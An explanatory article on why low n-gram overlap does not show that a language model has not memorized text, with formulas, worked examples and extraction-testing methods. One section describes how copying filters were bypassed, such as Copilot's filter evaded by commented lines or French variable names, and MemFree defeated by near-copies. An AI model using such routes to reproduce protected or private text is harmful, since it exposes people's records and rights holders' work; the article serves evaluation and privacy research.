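# Why Low N-gram Overlap Is Weak Evidence That a Language Model Has Not Memorized Text

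## What overlap checks compare, and what it means to memorize

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. Counting the n-grams that two texts share is a standard way to look for copying by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to write by processing very large collections of text. The count is easy to compute and repeat, and a long shared run is strong evidence of copying. A low count is harder to interpret because several different situations can produce it, including some in which the model has memorized the text. Even so, people often conclude from a low count that the model has not memorized it.

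Low overlap is taken as evidence against memorization in work on privacy, benchmarks and copyright. Van Velzen, van der Willigen and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents*, had a commercial model write artificial physiotherapy records modelled on those of 13 real patients. They compared the two sets by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared n-grams, and took the low score as a sign that their system was "not merely memorizing or reproducing existing expressions". *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) says that if the training text has no overlap with a benchmark, a standard set of questions on which developers score models, the model "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on". Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and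 copyright*, points to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study of copied books that treats the short length of an ordinary chatbot's longest copied run as evidence of "minimal" memorization.

### Which texts the check compares

These uses share a method and a vocabulary, but they compare different pairs of texts.

A privacy check compares synthetic output with private records. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) released 3,137 artificial case notes modelled on the files of a housing-support agency. Before release, they searched the agency's 63,142 real notes for any 10-gram that also occurred in the artificial ones, which they call a token-overlap audit. Their pipeline, like that of van Velzen and colleagues, included real notes as examples in the model's prompt but did not train the model on them, so any copying would have come from the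 prompt. The overlap score is still useful, but it measures copying from examples, which can only loosely be called memorizing.

A contamination check compares the text of a training corpus with a benchmark, so its result doesn't depend on whether a model was ever trained on that corpus. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes the usual procedure. The developers split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, built an index of the n-grams in those pieces, and searched every training document for a matching run of eight tokens. The report acknowledges that this search will miss paraphrased or translated benchmark items.

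A copyright audit compares a model's output with a protected work, so the auditor must first obtain the output. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its lawyers gave the model opening passages from *Times* articles and printed the continuations next to the originals. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) recounts OpenAI's reply that the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. Whatever the merits of that reply, auditors who use different prompts may get different scores from the same model.

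A low score in a contamination check is evidence about the training data, while a low score in a privacy check or copyright audit is evidence only about the outputs that were checked. Any memorization is in the trained model itself, and overlap checks don't measure it directly.

### How a model stores and produces text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with its own number. Cooper estimates that 50 tokens of English come to roughly 37 words, so eight tokens usually cover less text than eight words, and "8-gram" is ambiguous unless the unit is given. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of GPT-4 looked for shared stretches of 50 characters and those of Llama 3 for shared runs of eight tokens. A text of L units contains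 L − n + 1 n-grams, so the five-word sentence "the patient slept badly again" has three word 3-grams: "the patient slept", "patient slept badly" and "slept badly again".

Training adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its behaviour. Once training is over, the weights fix a probability for every possible next token after any given text. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, offer the example of a model that, after "The dog barked at the", gives "cat" a higher probability than "moon". The user supplies a prompt, which is the text to continue; the program picks a next token, appends it, and starts again from the lengthened text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities along the way. For tokens y₁ to yₖ after a prompt p:

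P(y₁ … yₖ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₖ | p, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

A model's output depends on how the program picks each token as well as on the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a prompt always gives the same output on the same hardware and settings. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives every token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding will reproduce the passage every time, but sampling will reproduce it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 194 attempts. An auditor who samples ten outputs will probably not see the whole passage, even though greedy decoding would recover all of it from the same weights.

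Commercial products add filters that can block prompts or outputs. Lemley and Cooper note that a public chatbot may therefore never show users text that its underlying model has memorized.

### Membership, memorization, extraction and harm

The word "memorized" often has to do duty for four separate facts about a text and a model.

A text is a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it was not. Anyone who has the corpus can check this, but they must first decide what counts as the same text. Liu and colleagues count a sequence as a member of a dataset if it shares at least one n-gram with any document there. Under this rule, only near-identical texts count as members when n is large, but remotely similar ones also count when n is small. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes a measure of difference and a tolerance,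 and calls a text a non-member only if nothing in the training data falls within the tolerance. A developer's report that a corpus contains no benchmark items therefore depends on the rule used, which is very often an n-gram rule, and the report cannot also serve as independent evidence that the rule was a good one.

A model has memorized a text when its weights hold information about that specific training text beyond what general knowledge of language would predict. The definition excludes general knowledge because models can reproduce some text without having stored it. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) give the example of counting sequences and repeating patterns, which a model can complete perfectly even if they never appeared in training.

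Researchers do not agree on a definition of memorization, and low overlap is better evidence against it under some definitions than others. Cooper and Grimmelmann, writing for lawyers, require that someone could reconstruct from the model, by whatever means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific piece of training data. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) describes verbatim memorization, in which the output exactly matches a training sequence, as the most popular notion, because the older definition involves retraining the model without a given text, which takes too much computation for large models. If memorizing means only reproducing text word for word, a low overlap score is nearly conclusive for the outputs examined. It is much weaker evidence if a model can also memorize a diagnosis, or the solution to a test question, and give it back in other words.

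Extraction is getting the model to output memorized text, either verbatim or near-verbatim (identical to the source except for a small, stated number of edits). Cooper and Grimmelmann call memorization a "back-end" phenomenon, which results from training, and extraction a "front-end" one, which depends on the prompt. A model has to have memorized a text before anyone can extract it, but after a failed attempt, another prompt or more samples might still succeed. Liu and colleagues distinguish extraction from completion. A model completes a text when it supplies the right ending, but calling this extraction requires a further check that the text was a member of the training set.

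Leakage is a broader term than extraction. It covers anything in a model or its outputs that reveals information about particular training records, including a paraphrase or a difference in probability.

Extraction does not necessarily lead to the harm that prompted the check, such as a privacy breach, an inflated benchmark score, or copyright infringement. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) argues that verbatim memorized text endangers a patient only when it is both clinically revealing and specific to that patient, and much clinical writing is template wording. In copyright, Cooper separates extraction from market substitution, which concerns whether a copy could replace buying the original. Harm can also occur without memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. No such picture existed for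 a model to memorize, but the likeness may still matter in law.

An invented example shows that some of these facts can hold without the others. A clinic trains a model on its notes, one of which reads "Panic attacks since losing her post as harbour master in May." Asked for a synthetic note, the model writes "Dismissed as a harbour master last spring, she now has episodes of panic." Suppose it would not have written this if the clinic had left her note out. The note is a member, and the model has memorized its content. Nobody has extracted the note by the near-verbatim standard, since the two sentences share no 3-gram of words, but her neighbours would recognise her at once. The same model also writes "Return to clinic if symptoms persist", which appears word for word in thousands of the clinic's notes. An overlap check flags that sentence, even though it harms no patient.

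### Three families of test

Overlap measures are the simplest of the three families. An overlap score is any number computed from shared surface strings, such as the share of n-grams in one text that also occur in another. BLEU is a more elaborate example. The tester needs only two texts. A privacy check compares the model's outputs with the private records, and a copyright audit compares them with the copyrighted work. A contamination check needs the training corpus, which outsiders often cannot get for commercial models. The computation is essentially a lookup, so it can cover an entire corpus. Overlap measures are also the only family that works without running a model.

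Attack-based tests include extraction and membership inference. In an extraction attack, the tester prompts the model and looks for training text in its output. A membership inference attack guesses, from a model or its outputs, whether a given record was in the training data. Some attacks need only outputs. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes one that gives the model the beginning of a document, samples several continuations, and measures how closely they resemble the real one. The resemblance should be greater for documents in the training data. This attack measures overlap, but its conclusion comes from comparing scores across documents. Other attacks need token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide in full. With these probabilities, the tester can use the product above to calculate the chance that the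 model generates a passage, without waiting 194 attempts for it to appear. With either kind of attack, a score means little until the tester knows how texts from outside the training data score, and some recent definitions of extraction include that comparison.

Two numbers describe how well such a test works. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the test wrongly flags. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the test scores a random member above a random non-member, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, three members might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four non-members 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Flagging everything above 0.6 catches two of the three members and wrongly flags one of the four non-members, a false-positive rate of 25%. Pairing each member with each non-member gives twelve pairs. The member scores higher in nine of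 them (four for the 0.9, three for the 0.7, two for the 0.4), so the AUC is 0.75.

The AUC is an average, so it can stay close to chance even when a few records are fully exposed. Suppose a test ranks one member in a hundred above every non-member and does no better than chance on the other ninety-nine. Its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, although one person's record is fully exposed. Lin and colleagues used their own membership test, which measured whether the real notes used as examples were closer to the synthetic notes than other real notes were. They set an AUC of 0.55 as the threshold for follow-up, which the exposure in this example would not reach. The false-positive rate at the chosen cut-off is more relevant to an accusation about one particular text.

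Counterfactual tests compare what happens when a text is in the training data with what happens when it is not. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) turns this into a definition. Let M(f, x) measure how well a trained model f does on a text x, for instance by the probability it gives to x. Then

mem(x) = average of M(f, x) over models trained with x − average of M(f, x) over models trained without x

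Reference models are models trained for comparison, with known records included or left out. *TRAP* (2026) explains that because both groups learn from the same kind of data, comparing them cancels out what a model would learn about x from everything else and leaves the effect of x itself. On this measure, the clinic's stock sentence scores close to zero because removing one note among thousands changes almost nothing, while the harbour master's note scores high if M reflects content as well as wording. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a training procedure outputs, starts from the same comparison. The averages require many trained models, but the same models can be reused for different texts, because a model trained on a random part of the corpus can serve as a "with" case for some texts and a "without" case for others. The tester still needs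 the corpus and the means to train on it repeatedly, which in practice limits the method to developers and to researchers working with smaller or fully open models.

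## Computing an overlap score and reading a low one

To compute an overlap score, the tester prepares two texts, splits them into units, chooses n, decides which parts to compare, counts the matches and sets a threshold for a hit. Developers make these choices differently, so the same pair of texts can pass one published check and fail another.

### From two texts to a number

Normalization removes differences that the tester considers irrelevant, usually in capitalization, punctuation and spacing. For GPT-3, OpenAI lowercased the text and stripped punctuation before counting words (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). For GPT-4, it kept only letters and digits (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched 46 terabytes of text with a case-sensitive index, which they warn may miss copies with small differences. Their search would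 miss a benchmark question retyped in capitals, for example, which the GPT-3 method would still find.

The units of an n-gram can be words, characters or the tokens of a particular model. Tokens are convenient for developers, whose data is already tokenized, but the amount of text in a token varies with the language. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a tokenizer built for English, and ten tokens covered only three words of Czech, "jsou v různých".

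A small n produces coincidental matches and a large n misses copies, and developers have mostly chosen n by rule of thumb. GPT-2's developers used 8-grams, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024). To measure GPT-3's overlap with benchmarks, OpenAI set n separately for each benchmark, at a length in words that about 95% of its items reached. On ordinary-language tasks, OpenAI kept n between 8 and 13 because shorter runs matched by accident and longer ones took too much computing. Ippolito and colleagues chose 10 tokens after looking at examples.

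The tester also decides which part of each text to compare. GPT-3's developers found that 94% of the items in DROP, a reading test, overlapped with the training data. But every matching document contained only the passage given to test-takers, not the questions or answers. Searching for only the questions would have given a score of zero.

The last step is to set a threshold for calling an item contaminated. GPT-3's developers called an item "dirty" if even one of its n-grams appeared in the training corpus. For GPT-4, OpenAI drew three random 50-character substrings from each item and counted the item as contaminated if any of them appeared in a training document. Xu and colleagues took the 50-character substring starting at each word and computed the share that appeared in the corpus. They called an item clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or above, using cut-offs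 from the developers of Llama 2.

A rule that flags any n-gram match and a rule that flags only a high share of matches can disagree about a long text. If a 1,000-word document contains one copied paragraph of 100 words, roughly a tenth of its n-grams match, so only the first rule flags it. Overlooking the paragraph may be reasonable for a benchmark question, but in a privacy check it could be somebody's medical history.

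### Four formulas

Let Gₙ(A) be the set of distinct n-grams in text A, and let vertical bars mean the number of items in a set.

**Containment** is the share of A's n-grams that also occur in B:

Cₙ(A, B) = |Gₙ(A) ∩ Gₙ(B)| / |Gₙ(A)|

**Jaccard similarity** divides the shared n-grams by all the n-grams in either text:

Jₙ(A, B) = |Gₙ(A) ∩ Gₙ(B)| / |Gₙ(A) ∪ Gₙ(B)|

**Longest common substring** is the length of the longest unbroken run that occurs in both texts:

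S(A, B) = the largest k for which A and B share a k-gram

**Edit distance**, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-unit insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn A into B. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a similarity between 0 and 1:

E(A, B) = 1 − Lev(A, B) / max(|A|, |B|), where |A| is here the length of A in units

The sentences "the patient slept badly again" and "the patient slept poorly again" each have three word 3-grams and share only one, "the patient slept". Containment is therefore 1/3, and Jaccard similarity is 1/5 because the sentences have five different 3-grams between them. Their longest common substring is three words, and their word-level edit distance is 1, which gives a similarity of 80%. The Jaccard score of 20% is correct, but reporting it alone would make the sentences look much less alike than they are.

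Containment depends on which text is being checked against the other, which matters when the texts differ in length. If a model outputs 50 words of a 100,000-word novel, the containment of the output in the novel is 100%. The containment of the novel in the output is about 0.04%, and so is the Jaccard similarity. Someone looking for a copied passage needs the first number. Jaccard similarity is better suited to finding whole documents that duplicate each other. GPT-3's developers used MinHash, a fast way of estimating it, to remove near-duplicate documents from their training data.

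Levenshtein distance, a form of edit distance, counts an inserted word as one edit. Hamming distance, a simpler measure, counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ, so one extra word near the beginning can misalign every later word. The abbreviation LCS can stand for either longest common substring or longest common subsequence. A subsequence may have gaps, so in the two sentences about the patient, the longest common subsequence is four words long, while the longest common substring is three.

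### Three changed words in fifty

Suppose someone copies a 50-word passage but replaces words 13, 26 and 39 with words that don't appear in the passage. The copy keeps 47 of the 50 words in place, or 94%. It contains 50 − 13 + 1 = 38 sequences of 13 consecutive words (13-grams). Those that start at words 1 to 13 include word 13, those that start at words 14 to 26 include word 26, and those that start at words 27 to 38 include word 39. None of them matches the original, even though a reader comparing the two passages would easily see that one was copied from the other.

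The unchanged stretches are 12, 12, 12 and 11 words long, so there is at least one match for any n up to 12. A stretch of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams, which gives the matches in the table. Changing every n-th word of any passage leaves no n-gram intact, and this takes as many changes as the passage length divided by n, rounded down.

| n, in words | n-grams in the copy | Still matching | Containment | Fewest changed words that leave no match |
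|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48 | 39 | 81% | 16 |
| 5 | 46 | 31 | 67% | 10 |
| 8 | 43 | 19 | 44% | 6 |
| 10 | 41 | 11 | 27% | 5 |
| 12 | 39 | 3 | 8% | 4 |
| 13 | 38 | 0 | 0% | 3 |

The published settings give different results for this copy. It counts as clean under GPT-3's one-match rule with n = 13. The other two results assume that every word has five letters and that the replacements share no letters with the words they replace. Under GPT-4's procedure, the copy has 250 letters and contains 201 substrings of 50 characters, 39 of which match the original. The chance that three random draws all miss is about (162/201)³, or 52%, so the procedure is about as likely to miss the copy as to flag it. The graded rule, with spaces left in, yields 42 substrings, of which 15 (36%) match, so the copy counts as suspicious.

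Lowering n therefore catches more altered copies, but it also adds coincidental matches. Ippolito and colleagues found the ten-token run "in New York City. He was a member of" in both a benchmark and their list of common training n-grams, though it could come from any number of biographies. Xu and colleagues traced one false match to a short benchmark question, "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in unrelated dialogue. At n = 3, almost any two English texts of some length will share at least one n-gram. A tester using small n has to know how much overlap unrelated texts show, and Cooper and colleagues set the same requirement for matches in a model's output.

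No choice of n helps with a thorough rewording. The two sentences about the harbour master in the clinic example share no 3-gram. Some small changes can also hide a match. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that tolerates substituted, inserted and deleted words, and applies it to a training corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. One benchmark question asks for the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. The corpus contains almost the same question with 139 and 19, followed by the solution. A model trained on that page could learn how to answer the benchmark question without seeing it.

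Liu and colleagues tested whether deleting n-gram matches from the training data stops a model from completing the deleted text. They trained a model from scratch and collected 50-token sequences whose second half it generated word for word when given the first. They then deleted those sequences from the training data and trained a new model on the rest. When they deleted only exact matches of all 50 tokens, the new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they used stricter filters that also deleted partial matches, about 1% were still completed. Some of the sequences that the new models still completed had near-duplicates or shorter fragments left in the data. The rest were predictable text such as counting sequences, and completing those is not evidence of memorization.

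The same researchers also produced this failure deliberately. They fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further) on data that shared no n-gram with a chosen target text but contained many shorter pieces of it. The model learned to complete the target word for word, even though someone checking the data by n-gram overlap would have concluded that the target was absent.

### A filter that sets the overlap to zero

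Ippolito and colleagues showed most clearly that low overlap does not mean little copying, because they forced the overlap to zero and then examined the copying that remained. Their filter, MemFree, checks each token the model proposes during generation to see whether it would complete an n-gram from the training data. If it would, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and tries the next candidate until one passes.

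Checking against hundreds of gigabytes of text at every token would be slow, so they stored the n-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that always detects a stored entry but occasionally reports one that is not there. They used 10-grams of tokens and stored only those that occurred at least ten times in the training data, since models mostly memorize repeated text. This kept the filter to 1.6 gigabytes, compared with 40.5 for all 10-grams. The design blocks every n-gram in the training data, but the version they ran left out those that occurred fewer than ten times.

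The test used four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 825 gigabytes of text. Each model received the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 strings from the Pile and generated the next 50 by greedy decoding.

Without the filter, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly. With the filter it reproduced four, all from texts that occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile and so were not on the list. But the average BLEU score between the filtered outputs and the true continuations stayed around 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, at every model size. In a sample of 6,000 outputs, most needed fewer than five changed tokens to pass the filter. This is unsurprising given the table above, since five changes in 50 units are enough to break every 10-gram.

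The changes were often trivial. After the filter blocked the next piece of "Wildlife", one model wrote "California Department of Fish and Wildife" and continued. In another output, "French Quarter" became "French quarter". This can happen without any intent to evade the filter. When the most probable token is blocked, the second most probable is often a variant spelling or a synonym, and after it the memorized text is again the most likely continuation.

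It is harder to say how much near-copying survived the filter, and the paper gives no single percentage. It counts an output as approximately memorized if its BLEU score exceeds 0.75, a cut-off chosen by reading examples, and cautions that this may count too many cases or too few. With no filter running, this definition yielded up to twice as many memorized texts as an exact-match count. Many of the outputs produced with the filter on that scored above 0.9 were lists of numbers or repetitive code, so part of the surviving similarity probably reflects predictable text rather than memorization. The misspelt agency names and altered prose are harder to explain that way.

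They also tried GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter that suppressed suggestions matching about 150 characters of public code. Given an ordinary prompt for a famous routine from the video game *Quake*, Copilot stopped before completing it. When the prompt put a comment sign in front of each line, or used French variable names, Copilot wrote out the routine in the same style. Given the openings of 42 open-source licences, one version of GPT-3 continued 30 of them nearly word for word. When the openings were in capitals, it continued 13, also in capitals. An overlap check would miss almost all of the copying in those 13 unless it ignored capitalization.

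These experiments are from 2022 and used models that are small or obsolete by present standards, but later tests on newer models suggest the same conclusion. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, trained a version of Llama 2 on news articles and applied MemFree to its output. The filter shortened exact matches, but text with misspellings, extra spaces or added line breaks got past it. They scored each method by how often it outperformed another randomly chosen method across eight measures of similarity. MemFree won 25% of its comparisons, against 20% for no protection and 54% for an instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text.

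In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured the undercount directly from token probabilities. From OLMo 2 32B, an open model, they could extract 1.42% of the tested Wikipedia sequences when they required exact wording and 2.57% when they allowed a few edits. For some sequences in their experiments, the probability of an exact copy was zero and the probability of a near-copy was above 85%, so an auditor who looked only for exact matches would miss those sequences no matter how many samples she drew.

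### How far a clean result should move a belief

The value of a clean result depends on how often the check would have come back clean anyway. Let c be the catch rate, the share of real cases that the check flags, and f the false-positive rate, here the share of texts without memorization that it flags. A clean result multiplies the odds of memorization by the likelihood ratio

LR(clean) = (1 − c) / (1 − f)

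A clean result is strong evidence against memorization when the ratio is near 0, but hardly any evidence when it is near 1.

If a model has memorized 100 of 200 texts, a randomly chosen text has a 50% chance of being memorized. A check with a 10% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate passes 90 of the memorized texts and 99 of the others. A text that passes therefore still has a 90/189, or about 48%, chance of being memorized, only about two percentage points lower than before the check. With the same false-positive rate, a 50% catch rate would lower the chance to about 34% (50/149), and a 95% catch rate would lower it to about 5% (5/104).

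The weak check is much better at confirming copying than at ruling it out. Of the 11 texts it flags, 10 are memorized, so a hit raises the probability of memorization from 50% to 91%. People who have seen such checks find real copying may reasonably trust the hits, but they can't judge from that experience how reliable the clean results are.

Nobody has measured the catch rate of most published checks. The GPT-4 report acknowledges that its method produces both false negatives and false positives, but gives a rate for neither. Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort the items their search had flagged as dirty, and found that 1% to 3% were false matches, depending on the corpus. They did not check the unflagged items for contamination that the search had missed, so its catch rate remains unknown.

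A check's catch rate also depends on the kind of leak. Suppose a check finds 95% of word-for-word copies and nothing else. If nine in ten leaks are word for word, it catches 85.5% of all leaks. If only one in ten is, because the model mostly paraphrases, the same check with the same settings catches 9.5%. A tester who reports the 95% and then concludes that nothing leaked has assumed that leaks are word-for-word copies.

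Filtering beforehand can make a low overlap score useless as evidence about memorization. If a developer has already blocked every output that contains a training 10-gram, a later search for 10-grams finds none whether or not the model has memorized anything. Both terms of the ratio are then equal, so LR is 1 and the probability doesn't change. The same holds if a developer removes all 13-gram matches with a benchmark from the training corpus and then counts 13-gram matches. Such a count can still show whether the filter worked. GPT-3's developers filtered out overlapping text before training, but later found that a bug had made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Retraining would have cost too much, so they left several benchmarks out of their results.

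Running several overlap checks adds little evidence, because they tend to miss the same things. Any two texts that share a 13-gram also share an 8-gram. If a search finds no shared 8-grams, a 13-gram search of the same texts, prepared the same way, will also find no matches and so adds no information. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios as if the checks were independent would overstate the evidence.

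A yes-or-no threshold also discards information. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* relies on scores that may be low in absolute terms. If a model's continuations of one document overlap with the original by 12% on average, and its continuations of comparable unseen documents overlap with their originals by 5%, the higher score is evidence that the model trained on the first document, although both scores would count as clean under a 20% threshold.

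### When a low score is informative

A low score is strong evidence when exact copying is the only concern. A company that wants to know whether its model's output contains any run of 50 words from a particular book can search for every such run. The search will find nearly all of them, missing only those hidden by software errors or by differences that normalization fails to remove. If it finds none, that settles the question for this output, but the model could still reproduce such a run in another.

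The reference text must also be complete. OpenAI checked the data from GPT-4's main phase of training for contamination, but says it did not check the much smaller dataset from the later phase, in which human ratings shaped the model's answers. It thought contamination there was unlikely. For GPT-3, it took the safer approach of searching its whole filtered corpus, although the model had trained on only 40% of the documents from the largest source. Outsiders who test a commercial model usually have to search a public web crawl instead of the actual training data, and finding no overlap there is weak evidence about documents that only the developer holds.

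Where inexact copying matters, testers need to measure how often the overlap check catches it. They can take texts known to be in the reference data, alter them as a model might (synonyms, reordered clauses, changed numbers, full paraphrase), and count how many the check still flags. The results apply only to the kinds of alteration tested, and testers should report each kind separately because an average would hide one that the check always misses.

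A more tolerant search can give an upper bound on the share of real matches that a stricter one finds. Yoneda and colleagues examined 2,564 items from seven benchmarks. Exact matching flagged 338. Their tolerant search flagged another 36, and reading these by hand confirmed 29 as real matches, of which 18 had small differences in wording and 11 had different numbers in the same problem. Even if all 338 exact hits were real, exact matching found at most 338 of 367 real matches, or 92%. The true figure may be far lower, because the tolerant search compares texts word by word and cannot match "U.S." with "United States" or recognise a paraphrased question.

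## Testing whether the model will reproduce the text

An overlap score describes whatever output someone happened to collect. In an extraction test, the tester chooses the prompt and tries to make the model produce one particular text. Success is strong evidence of memorization if the text is too long and unusual for the model to have guessed. How strongly a failure counts against memorization depends on how the tester tried, and can often be calculated.

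### Prompting with the opening of a text

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, called discoverable extraction. The tester splits a text from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often 50 tokens each. She gives the model only the prefix, has it generate as many tokens as the suffix contains, and compares the output with the suffix.

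For the clinic's note, the prefix might be "Panic attacks since losing her post as" and the suffix "harbour master in May". A model that has learned only how such notes usually read could continue with "a teacher last year". If it continues with "harbour master in May", it was very probably trained on the note. Real tests use longer suffixes because a model can sometimes produce a short one without having memorized it.

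Most testers use greedy decoding, so they judge each text from a single output. The technical reports for Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3 give extraction rates measured this way.

### Why one greedy output says little

Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable passage. Suppose the most probable next token has a probability of 55% and its best continuation has a probability of 20%, which gives 11% for the whole sequence. If the second most probable token has a probability of 40% and a memorized passage follows it with a probability of 95%, that sequence has a probability of 38%. Greedy decoding never produces it because it always picks the 55% token first.

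Hayes and colleagues found a training text that Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, did not fully reproduce under greedy decoding. Given the text's first 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 36 exactly. The token after those was only its second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different one and the rest of the output diverged. With the right token there, the model would have completed the text, because every remaining token was its first choice. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step instead gave a 16.2% chance of producing the whole continuation, so a user would need about six attempts, on average, to see it.

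Greedy decoding often misses text that a model can reproduce. The researchers tested 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with greedy decoding and 9.04% with sampling and no limit on attempts. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It made Pythia 1B look more prone to extraction than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size, but with sampling GPT-Neo 1.3B was more prone at every number of attempts.

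A greedy test can also overstate how much memorized text users see, because most chatbots sample their output and may depart from a passage that greedy decoding would complete. If an email counts as extracted only when it has at least a 50% chance of appearing within the allowed number of sampled attempts, Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 attempts per email to extract as many emails as greedy decoding does.

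### Computing the probability without sampling

Probabilistic extraction replaces the single verdict with the probability p that the model generates the exact suffix after the prefix. This is the product of next-token probabilities given earlier, with the prefix as the prompt. The tester can find p without generating any text by feeding the model the prefix and suffix together. In one pass, the model computes a probability for every possible next token at every position, given the real text up to that point. The tester then multiplies the probabilities of the actual suffix tokens. In practice, programs add logarithms, because a product of many small numbers can become too small for a computer to store accurately. The pass processes about as many tokens as one greedy output, and the tester can reuse its results to try other divisions between prefix and suffix.

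The result depends on the sampling settings. Hayes and colleagues used top-40 sampling, in which the program draws each token only from the 40 most probable. To calculate p under this setting, the tester sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the 40 so that they add up to 1. If any token of the suffix falls outside the top 40 at its position, p is zero for the whole suffix. This happened for roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 Enron emails, so the extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B stopped rising at about 9% however many samples the researchers allowed.

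*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to diffusion models, which fill in a passage over several steps, not strictly from left to right. For these models, p is the product of the probabilities of recovering each token at the step where it is filled in.

### How many samples a failure needs

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The probability that M independent attempts all fail is

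P(no match in M samples) = (1 − p)ᴹ

To bring this down to a chosen level d, the tester needs

M ≥ ln d / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005, or about 298.1, so she needs 299 samples to bring the chance of seeing nothing below 5%. With ten samples, that chance is about 90%. The table lists the number of samples the formula gives for other cases.

| Probability p of the text in one sample | Samples for a 50% chance of seeing it | For a 95% chance | For a 99.5% chance |
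|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 528 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 5,296 |

If a model has a small probability p of reproducing a passage in a single sample, it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 samples from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with it.

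A few failed attempts to make a model reproduce a text are weak evidence that it hasn't memorized the text. Suppose a model has memorized half of the texts under test, produces each of those with probability 0.01 per attempt, and never produces the others. After ten failed attempts on a given text, the chance that the model has memorized it is still about 47%, and after 299 it is about 5%.

However, an auditor who can only sample from the model does not know p. If she draws 299 samples and finds no match, she has good evidence that p is below 0.01, but the model may still have memorized the text with a smaller p. Whether a smaller p matters depends on the text. Hayes and colleagues point out that someone looking for a credit-card number can check each candidate against an outside source, so one success among many attempts may be enough.

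### Adding up the near-copies

A model's output can fail an exact-match test because of one punctuation mark. In their study of near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model, 25 tokens from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in its training data. The prompt stopped partway through the sentence about Tom and Daisy, who "smashed up things and creatures and then retreated", with 32 tokens of the sentence remaining.

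The greedy output had a probability of 0.1477, but it failed the exact-match test because it differed from the book by one punctuation token. The exact suffix had a probability of 0.1431, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts. A third version, two token edits from the original, had a probability of 0.0671. A reader would take all three for the same sentence, and their combined probability was 0.3579.

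Near-verbatim extraction risk extends this sum to every continuation within a set edit distance of the suffix. With a tolerance of e edits,

R(e) = the sum of P(v | prefix) over all continuations v with Lev(v, suffix) ≤ e

When e is 0, only the exact suffix qualifies and R equals p. Cooper and colleagues count edits in tokens and usually allow up to five in a 50-token suffix. A copy with three changed tokens would therefore count, even though it may share no 13-gram with the original.

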